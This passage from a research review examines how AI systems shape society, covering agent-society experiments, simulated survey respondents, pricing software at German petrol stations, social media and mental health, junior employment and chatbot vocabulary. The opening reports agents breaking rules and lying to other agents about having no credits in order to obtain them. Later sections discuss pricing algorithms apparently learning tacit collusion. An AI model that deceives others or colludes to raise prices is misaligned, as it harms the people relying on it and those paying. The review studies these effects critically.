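The world with all four models provides some evidence that agents influence each other's behaviour. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% when they lived with other models. Claude agents committed no violations when they lived only with each other, and three in about 8,000 actions in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on which other agents it lives with.

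The Claude change is too small to support this, and the Grok comparison relies on three agents in one reported run. Akkil and colleagues say each world followed the same general course when they repeated it, but with different numbers, and they don't claim to have ranked the models.

The study is more useful as a warning about measurement, because counting only crimes would have missed the lying. The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none when the records showed it had some.

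Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has more than two million registered accounts, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents there for a month and found that they responded to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities. This fits the experiments on conventions, but nobody assigned the agents to communities at random, so agents with similar instructions may simply have gathered in the same places.

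### Language models in place of people

A simulation of human development has to include people, and some researchers use language models to play them. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In economic games, the figure was only 66%.

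Later results are less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested simulated "twins" of real people in 19 studies and found that the correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2. A model may therefore predict what most people will say without capturing how individuals differ. Those differences matter for slow social effects, because a group can fall behind even when the average looks fine.

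Earlier studies reviewed by Alisch and colleagues found that language models simulating groups of people can reproduce several features of human friendship networks. But the simulated people agree with each other too readily, and they are more strongly biased than real people toward partners like themselves, especially in politics.

Another way to check a simulation is to compare it with classic models of society. In Thomas Schelling's model of housing, mild preferences about neighbours can produce strong segregation. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a method for running such models twice, once with the original simple rules and once with language models making the decisions. Agreement between the two runs would be weak evidence of realism, because a language model may have learned Schelling's famous result from its training data, and the simple rules are themselves only a rough description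 of people.

The job-application case is harder to simulate because a language model that plays a pupil doesn't write worse after a year without practice. Researchers would have to add a rule for how quickly pupils lose the skill, and the simulation would then return whatever decline they had assumed. The same is true of health, loneliness and other outcomes that depend on human bodies and lives.

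### From experiments to societies

Some AI safety researchers nevertheless want much larger experiments, in which populations of agents trade, negotiate and govern themselves. They argue that AI's effect on society depends on how agents interact as well as what each agent is like, but that most safety research studies only the individual agents. Large experiments could compare rules, audits or negotiation procedures before anyone adopts them, and might reveal effects that simple equations leave out. Armies have used war games for similar reasons for more than a century.

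The argument for using simulations is strongest when they study AI systems themselves, because the experiment can test the real system. For example, researchers can test the same pricing agent that a shop would use, whereas a language model is a doubtful substitute for a human voter.

Researchers running these experiments can try only a tiny fraction of the possible starting conditions. Realistic experiments can be dangerous, since agents with internet access can do real damage. No team of people can read everything that thousands of agents write. AI classifiers can help, but they make mistakes. In the mixed *Emergence World* population, a classifier flagged 28 cases of deception, and a check against the records confirmed only 12.

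An experiment can cover a feedback loop that runs entirely between AI systems, because the agents can act quickly. Pricing agents, for example, can get through years of price changes in an afternoon. A loop that passes through people can't be sped up this way, since a school takes years to change its curriculum and pupils take years to grow up.

Developers also keep replacing their models, so the bias toward first offers that Microsoft researchers found in 2025 may already be weaker. Researchers can repeat an experiment with each new model, but that shows only what has changed so far.

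Findings that an effect exists are probably more likely to last than estimates of its size, because in these experiments they carried over much better from one model to another. All four models in the letter game formed conventions, but the minority needed to overturn one ranged from 2% to 67%. Every model in the Microsoft market favoured the first offer, though the strength of that preference differed several-fold. Pricing agents charged high prices in several kinds of market, but how high depended on the wording of their instructions.

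Such experiments can therefore show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates in society or how strong it is there. Suppose an experiment with real writing and screening assistants found that their feedback loop halves a plain letter's chance of leading to an interview. If 80% of employers let their screening assistants learn in this way, an applicant who writes her own letters would lose about 40% of her interviews. If only 10% did, she would lose about 5%. No simulation can supply that percentage, because it depends on what employers actually do.

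## Cases where the effect of a technology could be isolated

German petrol stations' prices are public, unlike most of what employers do with screening assistants. The public data helped economists measure what happened after pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to the stations in 2017. Research on social media and young people's mental health started earlier but has produced much less agreement.

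### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel nearby. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study how pricing software affects competition. The data, described in an earlier working paper with the same title (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), cover 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The researchers looked mainly at margins (the pump price minus value-added tax and the regional wholesale price) because pump prices also move with the price of oil. The average margin was 8.3 cents per litre.

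No public list shows which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred it from how each station's prices behaved. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the version accepted for publication, which followed four markers:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to a rival's price change
- how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil
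- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each marker, the researchers tested every week as a possible turning point and kept the week with the clearest change. Because a change in one marker could have many causes, such as a new manager, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two markers changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017, when software companies were promoting these tools in Germany. The 2021 working paper used three markers and classified about 30% of stations as adopters.

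These dates are still inferences. A trade magazine had reported that software from the Danish company a2i Systems was available in Germany, but the company told the researchers it had never been active there.

Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect profits. A well-run station might buy the software and would have earned more anyway. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a station adopts the software but should not affect its profits in any other way. They chose the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. A headquarters that subsidises the software makes adoption more likely at all its stations, but probably doesn't offer the subsidy because of conditions at one of them. As a check, in the working paper, the researchers repeated the analysis with a randomly chosen brand instead of the station's own and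 found no effect.

Clark and Ershov estimate by this method that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. The software could have done this by predicting demand better, which would help any station, or by weakening competition, which would help only stations that have competitors. In the published study, margins rose only at stations with a competitor in the same postcode. This also counts against the possibility that adopting brands had simply decided to charge more everywhere, since their stations without local competitors would then have raised prices too.

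The most informative comparison is among markets with two stations. In the 2021 working paper, margins didn't change if only one station adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents per litre if both did. In the two-by-two design described earlier, the whole rise counts as an interaction effect. Pump prices rose by 4 cents per litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. In the published study, margins in markets with three stations also rose only if all three adopted.

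One adopter makes little difference because a station that raises its price alone loses customers to a nearby rival. Two stations can both charge more if each expects the other to match any price cut immediately. Signs of this appeared where every station had adopted. Stations there became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

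### How large the effect was, and what caused it

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. For markets where every station adopted, the estimates changed as the researchers revised their methods:

| Version | Markets | Rise in margins |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | Two stations | 28% |
| 2021 working paper | Two stations | 38% |
| Version accepted for publication | Two or three stations | Almost 40% |
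| Ershov's talk after publication | Two or three stations | 30% |

The first figure comes from the abstract that Assad released through Queen's University in Canada, and the last from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), MSI's announcement of the talk. The published abstract gives no percentage, and the older estimate of 28% is still cited. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), for example, attributes it to the 2024 article. A range of 30% to 40% seems reasonable. The average effect on all adopters also changed, from 9% in both working papers to 15% in the accepted version.

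Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the pricing programs. The researchers think the programs needed that time to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

Simulated programs learn much more slowly than this. German stations change prices about once an hour on average, or fewer than 9,000 times a year. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern learning method than the one in the simulations described earlier, and it still needed about 50,000 rounds, or nearly six years at one round an hour. Commercial programs may have a head start because, according to Clark and Ershov, the programs train on historical data before they set any prices. If they don't, something other than learned collusion may explain the rise.

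Hammond and colleagues think the results strongly suggest that the algorithms adapted to collude. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rates the 2020 version of the study only a "weak positive" and notes that it's unclear whether competing stations used the same algorithm. If they did, the supplier's design might explain the high prices, even if no program learned to cooperate with another. Clark and Ershov therefore want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand. The study makes a good case that joint adoption weakened competition, but how it did so is much less certain.

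The result may not apply to other markets either. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that online sellers cut their prices by about 17% when they started using automatic repricing tools, and that market prices fell by almost 10%. Some software companies responded with a "resetting" strategy of regularly raising prices in the hope that competitors will follow.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

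Facebook began at Harvard in 2004 and reached other US colleges at different times before opening to the general public in 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates on which it arrived at each college with a health survey that many colleges were already running. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at colleges that got Facebook) − (change at colleges still without it)

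Suppose a score for poor mental health rises by 5 points at the first group of colleges and by 3 points at the second over the same period (the numbers are invented). The estimated effect is 2 points, because whatever caused the other 3 affected both groups. The method assumes that without Facebook, the scores would have changed by the same amount in both groups, even if they started at different levels.

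Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations on an index of survey answers. This is small for the average student. But if scores follow a bell curve and 10% of students were above some threshold for serious problems, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 11.6%. Students also said more often that poor mental health was affecting their studies. Braghieri and colleagues found signs that the cause was students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

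News reports give conflicting percentages for the same study. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, reports increases of 9% in depression and 12% in generalised anxiety disorder. The Times of Israel's *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* gives 7% and 20%, perhaps because the survey measured these conditions in more than one way. The study compared whole colleges, so its estimate includes any effect on students who never joined Facebook. The Times of Israel article wrongly describes the figures as comparing students with and without an account.

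The study is unusually relevant to indirect effects because it included non-users. However, it covered college students and an early version of Facebook used on computers. Today's teenagers use different platforms, on phones, and algorithms select their feeds.

### Why quitting alone is a different experiment

Other researchers have paid people to stop using social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned some US Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) studied about 35,000 people before the 2020 election and found smaller improvements, of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, when people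 deactivated for six weeks instead of one.

These experiments measure what happens when one person leaves and almost everyone else stays. A teenager who leaves may feel better because she compares herself with others less, or worse because her friends now make plans without her. If her whole class left, they might go back to making plans in person, an effect that even a larger trial on individuals would not measure.

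*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports that college students wanted $59, on average, to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to give it up. These preferences don't measure mental health, but they suggest that many students use TikTok partly because others do.

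The deactivation results are similar in size to the effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges. This similarity doesn't reliably show that peer effects are small, because the studies covered people of different ages, different versions of the platforms and different lengths of time.

### The dispute over teenagers

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. In several countries, the rise began as smartphones spread, and it was especially steep among girls. Haidt thinks much of the harm comes from how many teenagers are online, because even a teenager who stays offline has few friends to meet in person once everyone else is online.

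Candice Odgers, also a psychologist, replied in a review in *Nature* that the evidence is mostly correlational. Teenagers who are already depressed may use social media more, and the rise has other possible causes, such as economic hardship. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Przybylski and Matti Vuorre later compared Facebook's spread with well-being in 72 countries and found no sign of widespread harm.

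Haidt and his collaborators object that the 0.4% figure combines boys with girls, and combines social media with other screen time, including television. They estimate the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which corresponds to 2% to 4% of the variation.

Both figures compare individuals, so they would miss any harm that heavy users and non-users share, like the loss from other people's use in the writing example. The 72-country comparison could detect a shared loss, but many other things changed in those countries, and an effect on teenage girls might not show up in a national average. Critics can fairly respond that an effect still needs evidence, even if comparisons between individuals cannot reveal it.

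Reviews of the experiments haven't ended the disagreement. Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 social media experiments and found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch reanalysed them and argued that breaks longer than a week improve mental health, while very short ones may cause something like withdrawal. The US National Academies reviewed the wider literature and concluded in 2023 that it did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level.

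Evaluations of school phone policies come closer to testing a change across a whole peer group, but their results also conflict. In England, Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 secondary schools and found no difference in pupils' mental well-being between schools that restricted phones and those that allowed them. Pupils at the restrictive schools didn't spend significantly less time on their phones over the whole week. In Norway, where schools introduced bans in different years, Abrahamsson (2024) found that girls sought less treatment for psychological symptoms after a ban. The Norwegian design is stronger, because the English study compared schools at one point in time and other differences between them may have affected the result.

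In December 2025, Australia began requiring major platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law affects whole peer groups, but it took effect nationwide on one day, so no Australian region can serve as a comparison. Sixteen-year-olds are also a poor comparison group because many of their friends lost access.

The Facebook study supports Haidt's claim that a social network can harm a peer group. The evidence that later platforms caused most of the rise in teenage depression is much weaker, so the critics' caution about that claim seems justified.

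### Why one estimate took three years and the other eighteen

The petrol researchers released their first estimate in 2020, three years after the software became widely available, and published it in a journal in 2024. The estimate for Facebook was published 18 years after the site first appeared at colleges. Researchers still disagree about Instagram's effects 16 years after its launch in 2010.

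| | Pricing software | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| **Known exposure** | Inferred from price records | Arrival dates known for colleges; later use mostly self-reported |
| **Comparison group** | Local monopolies and markets with no adopters or only one | Colleges still waiting for Facebook; few good comparisons after 2006 |
| **Clear outcome** | Margin in cents per litre | Survey answers about many symptoms |
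| **Delay** | About a year | Uncertain, possibly years |
| **Data access** | Every price change, public by law | Health surveys; companies hold most usage records |

The petrol study was at a disadvantage on one point. Researchers knew when Facebook reached each college, but they had to estimate when each station adopted its software, which was possible only because the price records were so detailed. The same records supplied the outcome data and, because they began before most stations adopted the software, a baseline.

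Little of the 18 years before the estimate was spent waiting for data. The health survey was already running before Facebook existed, and by the late 2000s it had collected the answers the study needed. Researchers could have produced the estimate a decade earlier by combining those answers with the dates Facebook arrived at each college. The comparison group, colleges that did not yet have Facebook, existed for only about two years. If colleges had not been running the survey during that time, nobody could have reconstructed the comparison afterwards.

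Good data can't replace a comparison group. When a new German rule on fuel prices came into force, the Düsseldorf competition research institute DICE and the research centre ZEW compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after. They found that margins had risen, particularly on petrol. But the effect on diesel prices remained unclear because a war was causing large swings in the international diesel market.

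### Natural experiments on access to AI

Several researchers have looked for similar opportunities with generative AI. One arose on 31 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions that led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. Access to ChatGPT increased developers' code output, knowledge sharing and learning of new skills by roughly 6% to 10%. Some Italians evaded the block, so the effect of losing access completely could be larger. Four weeks is also too short to show whether relying on ChatGPT for years makes developers better or worse at working without it.

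Outages are even shorter. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading in US shares fell while ChatGPT was unavailable, especially in companies that had recently been in the news. This shows that some investors had come to depend on it within a few years of its release, but not how their trading skills or savings changed over that time.

A staggered release can last longer. An online petition site introduced a tool that helps people write petitions with AI. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from the United States, Britain and Canada with petitions from Australia, which served as the control. The tool changed the wording of petitions and made them more alike, but it didn't make them more successful. Because the study compared whole countries, its results could include effects on people who wrote without the tool. For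 example, if AI-written petitions had crowded out the others, the average outcomes would reflect both groups.

Changes in the supply of AI can also help isolate its effects. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) compares reviews from unverified and verified customers in the week before and the week after each date on which OpenAI's models became cheaper or better. The short window makes it less likely that something else caused a change, but it also excludes effects that take longer than a week to appear.

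Most AI tools reached everyone at once, which makes the comparison much harder. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares researchers at institutions in different language settings, but both groups had access to ChatGPT and the data don't record who used it. The paper therefore describes its result as a difference in how the groups changed after 2022, not as an effect of adopting AI. It also notes that some articles published in 2023 were written before ChatGPT existed.

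*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested whether people posted fewer questions in Reddit communities where a chatbot could answer them, compared with communities where people seek support from other people. Another problem was that the two kinds of community were already diverging before ChatGPT's release, at rates close to the effects the study was meant to measure.

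Suppose one group of communities was already losing 1% of its posts every month relative to another group before ChatGPT's release. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, the first group's average monthly posts, relative to the second's, would be about 11% lower in the year after the release than in the year before. Researchers can try to subtract the earlier trend, but they have to assume it would have continued at the same rate.

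These studies all concern the use of AI or changes that followed its release, and none isolates an effect of one AI system on another. The Reddit study is relevant because fewer human answers online would leave less human-written text for training later models, but it doesn't examine those models.

A natural experiment on interaction would need one group of AI systems to change while researchers observe another. Suppose some regions banned screening assistants a few years before others, while writing assistants were available everywhere. Researchers could compare how applicants' letters and unaided writing changed in the two groups of regions. They would need records of which employers used screening assistants before the bans, and writing tests from both groups of regions that began before the first ban took effect.

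## Population trends that may carry an AI effect

Without a natural experiment of that kind, researchers look for AI's influence in population trends. Three have attracted particular attention: a fall in some jobs for young workers, a change in how scientists write, and a drop in how much doctors detect when they work without AI. The evidence that AI is responsible is strong for scientists' vocabulary but disputed for jobs and doctors' skills.

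### Jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The data come from ADP, a payroll processing company. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees each month.

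The exposure scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model alone would be enough, and half if it would need extra software:

exposure = (tasks needing only the model + ½ × tasks needing extra software) / all tasks

Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 8 need only the model and 6 need extra software. The 6 tasks count half, so the occupation's score is (8 + 3) / 20, or 0.55. The score measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether employers use it.

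Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide occupations into five groups by this score. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is therefore:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Total employment among young workers in the sample fell by only 2%, and employment across all ages rose by about 6%, so the researchers find no evidence of widespread job loss.

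Several details are consistent with an effect of AI. Employment grew about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations, which counts against causes that would affect everyone in an occupation. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. The declines were largest in occupations where people tend to have the chatbot Claude do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to support their own work. The gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms or adjusted for exposure to rising interest rates.

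Other details fit an AI effect less well. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the drop for young workers in the most exposed group, compared with the least exposed, from 18 points to 9. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn from books, but graduate jobs may also have declined for reasons unrelated to AI.

Early in the pandemic, the exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones, so part of their later relative fall of about 30 points only reversed that gain. A national survey shows a gap of 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in ADP's records, although the two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

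*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found a similar pattern in US administrative records, where employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12% in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Some of these trends had already begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have mistaken an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. Both spread through largely the same occupations, and exposure to the two has a rank correlation of 0.77 across 683 occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank high on both, while electricians and janitors rank low. Remote work could discourage junior hiring because beginners are harder to supervise from a distance and may learn more slowly.

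Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They estimated how far the junior share of new hires changed after 2022 for each standard deviation of exposure. Within firms, the results were:

| Exposure to | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.88 points | −1.57 points |
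| Generative AI | −1.59 points | −0.45 points |

Remote work and AI each look like a good explanation when tested alone, but when both are in the same regression, most of the remote work effect remains and most of the AI effect disappears. Firms that offered remote jobs in 2021–22 also hired a smaller share of juniors afterwards than firms with similar exposure that didn't. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI on jobs, and their data end in 2025.

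Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. One possible reason for the disagreement is that they identified junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a seniority rating based on job titles and CVs.

Timing doesn't settle the question either. The economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years. Both could be right if, as Deming's title suggests, remote work first split office jobs into tasks that AI could then take over.

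Unemployment figures show little sign of an AI effect so far. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the survey behind the official US unemployment rate to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Their unemployment didn't spike compared with earlier summers or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. The rate was 7.3%, higher than a year earlier but within its normal range, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*. Counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one as unemployed didn't change the conclusion.

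This null result is compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, so employment in an exposed occupation can fall without unemployment rising. The survey also covers far fewer people than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest effect.

To tell whether AI or remote work is the main cause of the fall in junior hiring, researchers would need to know when each employer started using AI and where its staff work. If AI is the main cause, junior hiring should fall at firms that adopt it even if everyone works on site. If remote work is the main cause, junior hiring should fall at remote firms that don't use AI, and recover where staff return to the office. ADP's records can't supply this information because the firms are anonymous, and Lambert and Schindler had no measure of actual AI use on a large enough scale. Firms also choose when to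 adopt AI, so even this comparison would be weaker evidence than an experiment.

None of these studies tests whether AI systems affect one another. The exposure score describes what one model could do with one task, but interactions between systems could also reduce junior hiring through the application process. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a freelance work website and found that employers valued tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterwards. Employers who can't judge beginners by their letters may prefer people with a track record. Screening assistants that learn this preference could strengthen it. Nobody knows how much of the 19% gap, if any, arises this way.

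### Words that chatbots favour

The change in scientists' vocabulary is easier to attribute. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from research on deaths during the pandemic, which compares actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They counted how many of 14 million biomedical abstracts contained each word, and extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024 without chatbots. If p is the actual frequency and q the prediction, then:

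excess gap = p − q

excess ratio = p / q

The ratio of actual to predicted frequency is better for picking out rare words, while the gap between the two is better for common ones. "Delves" was 28 times as frequent as predicted. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than predicted, which suggests that AI had processed at least 4.5% of abstracts. The combined gap was 11 points for a group of ten common words and also for a separate group of 222 rarer words. Kobak and colleagues concluded that scientists had used AI on at least 10% of abstracts in 2024. They raised this minimum to 13.5% in the 2025 journal version.

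Vocabulary also changes because of fashions and new research topics, but those changes look different from the one in 2024. The words that became unexpectedly common during the pandemic were almost all about subject matter, such as "respiratory", while those in 2024 were almost all style words, two-thirds of them verbs.

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) adds a more direct check by comparing nearly 10,000 abstracts generated with ChatGPT for the study with human ones on the same topics. The researchers attributed a word's rise to AI only if the rise was sharp and had no other obvious explanation, and if ChatGPT used the word much more than people did. This resembles fingerprinting in climate science because the researchers can observe the pattern AI produces separately from the trend they want to explain, which economists cannot do for jobs.

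More recent studies suggest that the trend has continued. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak analysed full papers instead of abstracts in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), and found excess AI-associated vocabulary in 89% of open-access biomedical papers by the end of 2025. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 10%, because a full paper contains much more text in which AI use can show up. A paper in which a chatbot polished one paragraph may also count the same as one the chatbot wrote entirely.

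The changes vary by word and field. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) compared word use in preprints on AI, quantitative biology, statistics and medicine with earlier trends. "Intricate" and "pivotal" rose above their expected levels in all four fields, while "hence" fell below its expected level in AI and statistics. Words that express caution declined in biology and statistics and increased in medicine, with no clear change in AI. These results don't support the claim that chatbots are making scientists in general sound more certain.

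### Have people started to talk like chatbots?

Speech is a better test than writing of whether chatbots have changed how people use language, because people usually talk without a chatbot's help, while their writing may include sentences pasted from one. Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, studied recordings of about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. They estimated how often speakers would have used certain words if ChatGPT hadn't existed, and found an abrupt increase after its release in words that it uses disproportionately often, including "delve", "swift" and "meticulous". In an earlier version of the study, based on about 280,000 videos, speakers used some of these words up to 51% more often than before, according to The Verge.

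Another explanation is that speakers were reading scripts written by a chatbot, which is plausible for talks but less so for conversations. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) studied 22 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts and found a moderate increase in AI-associated words, but no consistent change in the synonyms of those words. However, some of the AI-associated words were already becoming more popular before 2022, and speakers may have picked them up from colleagues or articles. If AI wrote those articles, it would have indirectly affected the speech of people who never used a chatbot.

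Such imitation would also complicate the estimates for scientific papers. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) explains that the excess gives a minimum for AI use because every surplus word must be in an abstract that AI has processed. The excess no longer gives a minimum if scientists start using "delve" themselves. The same rise could then come from more scientists using AI or from a change in how people who don't use it write.

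Handwritten exam essays could help separate these explanations. If AI-favoured words also become more common in essays that students write under supervision, people have probably absorbed them. If the increase appears only in text written on a computer, most of it probably comes from chatbots' direct help. Researchers would need essays from before 2022 on similar questions for comparison.

A change in vocabulary isn't necessarily a loss, since many scientists may be using AI for help with a foreign language. Kobak and colleagues found a gap of more than 15 points in China, South Korea and Taiwan, compared with at most 4 in the United Kingdom and Australia, although native speakers may also be better at removing the telltale words. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that researchers posted more papers after they appeared to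 start using AI, but that polished writing became a less reliable sign of a good paper. Polished letters similarly became less informative to employers in the job-application case.

These studies don't test interaction among AI systems either. A loop could form if chatbots add the words they overuse to journal articles and later models learn from those articles. To detect such a loop, researchers would have to check whether words overused by one developer's models also appear unusually often in the output of other developers' later models, and rule out shared human-written sources. Word counts may also become less useful over time. Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve" became less common in abstracts soon after people drew attention to it in early 2024, while other words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "significant", kept becoming more common.

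### What doctors find without AI

Skills matter more directly for human development than vocabulary does. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software analyses video during a colonoscopy and marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After its introduction, doctors used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

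The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result doesn't come from beginners who had never learned to work without AI.

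Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less attentive after getting used to the software's help. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without AI, and the centres also did more colonoscopies in the later period (1,382, including those with AI, compared with 795 before). Tired or hurried doctors could have missed more adenomas even if the software had not affected their skills.

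The results with AI are also consistent with this explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI, below their unaided rate before its introduction. The difference could be due to chance, but it is still surprising because AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7% in 44 randomised trials reviewed by Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024). Either the doctors' attention had declined so much that AI only partly made up for it, or a heavier workload or a different mix of patients had lowered detection both with and without AI.

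The missing comparison is with hospitals that had the same increase in workload but no AI. If detection rates also fell there, workload would be the better explanation. If those rates held steady, the case for lost skill would be much stronger, especially if the doctors who had used AI most had the largest declines and recovered after a few months without it. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue or doctors would adapt.

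The study involved one kind of AI system helping individual doctors, so it provides no evidence about interaction among systems.

### Students and other professionals

The best evidence on students comes from short experiments, because there are no multi-year studies of unaided writing. These experiments show that the effect of AI on learning depends heavily on how people use it.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly while they had it, but scored 17% lower than the control group on a later test without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in test scores.

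People's writing may improve with AI if they learn from its examples. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned adults to practise writing cover letters with or without AI. Those who practised with it wrote better letters unaided, even a day later. The study measured a gain in the same skill that declines in the invented job-application case, but a day is very short compared with a school career.

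Some of the best evidence that follows the same professionals over time comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced resolved about 30% more. When it broke down, agents who had worked with it still performed better than they had before its introduction, which suggests they had learned from its advice.

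This result may differ from that of the Polish doctors because the support software showed new agents how skilled colleagues handled a problem, whereas the colonoscopy software took over part of a task that experienced doctors already did well. Both results could therefore be right. For a direct comparison, researchers could give the same software to beginners and experts, switch it off at random times over several years, and test both groups without it.

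### Why interaction stays hidden in a trend

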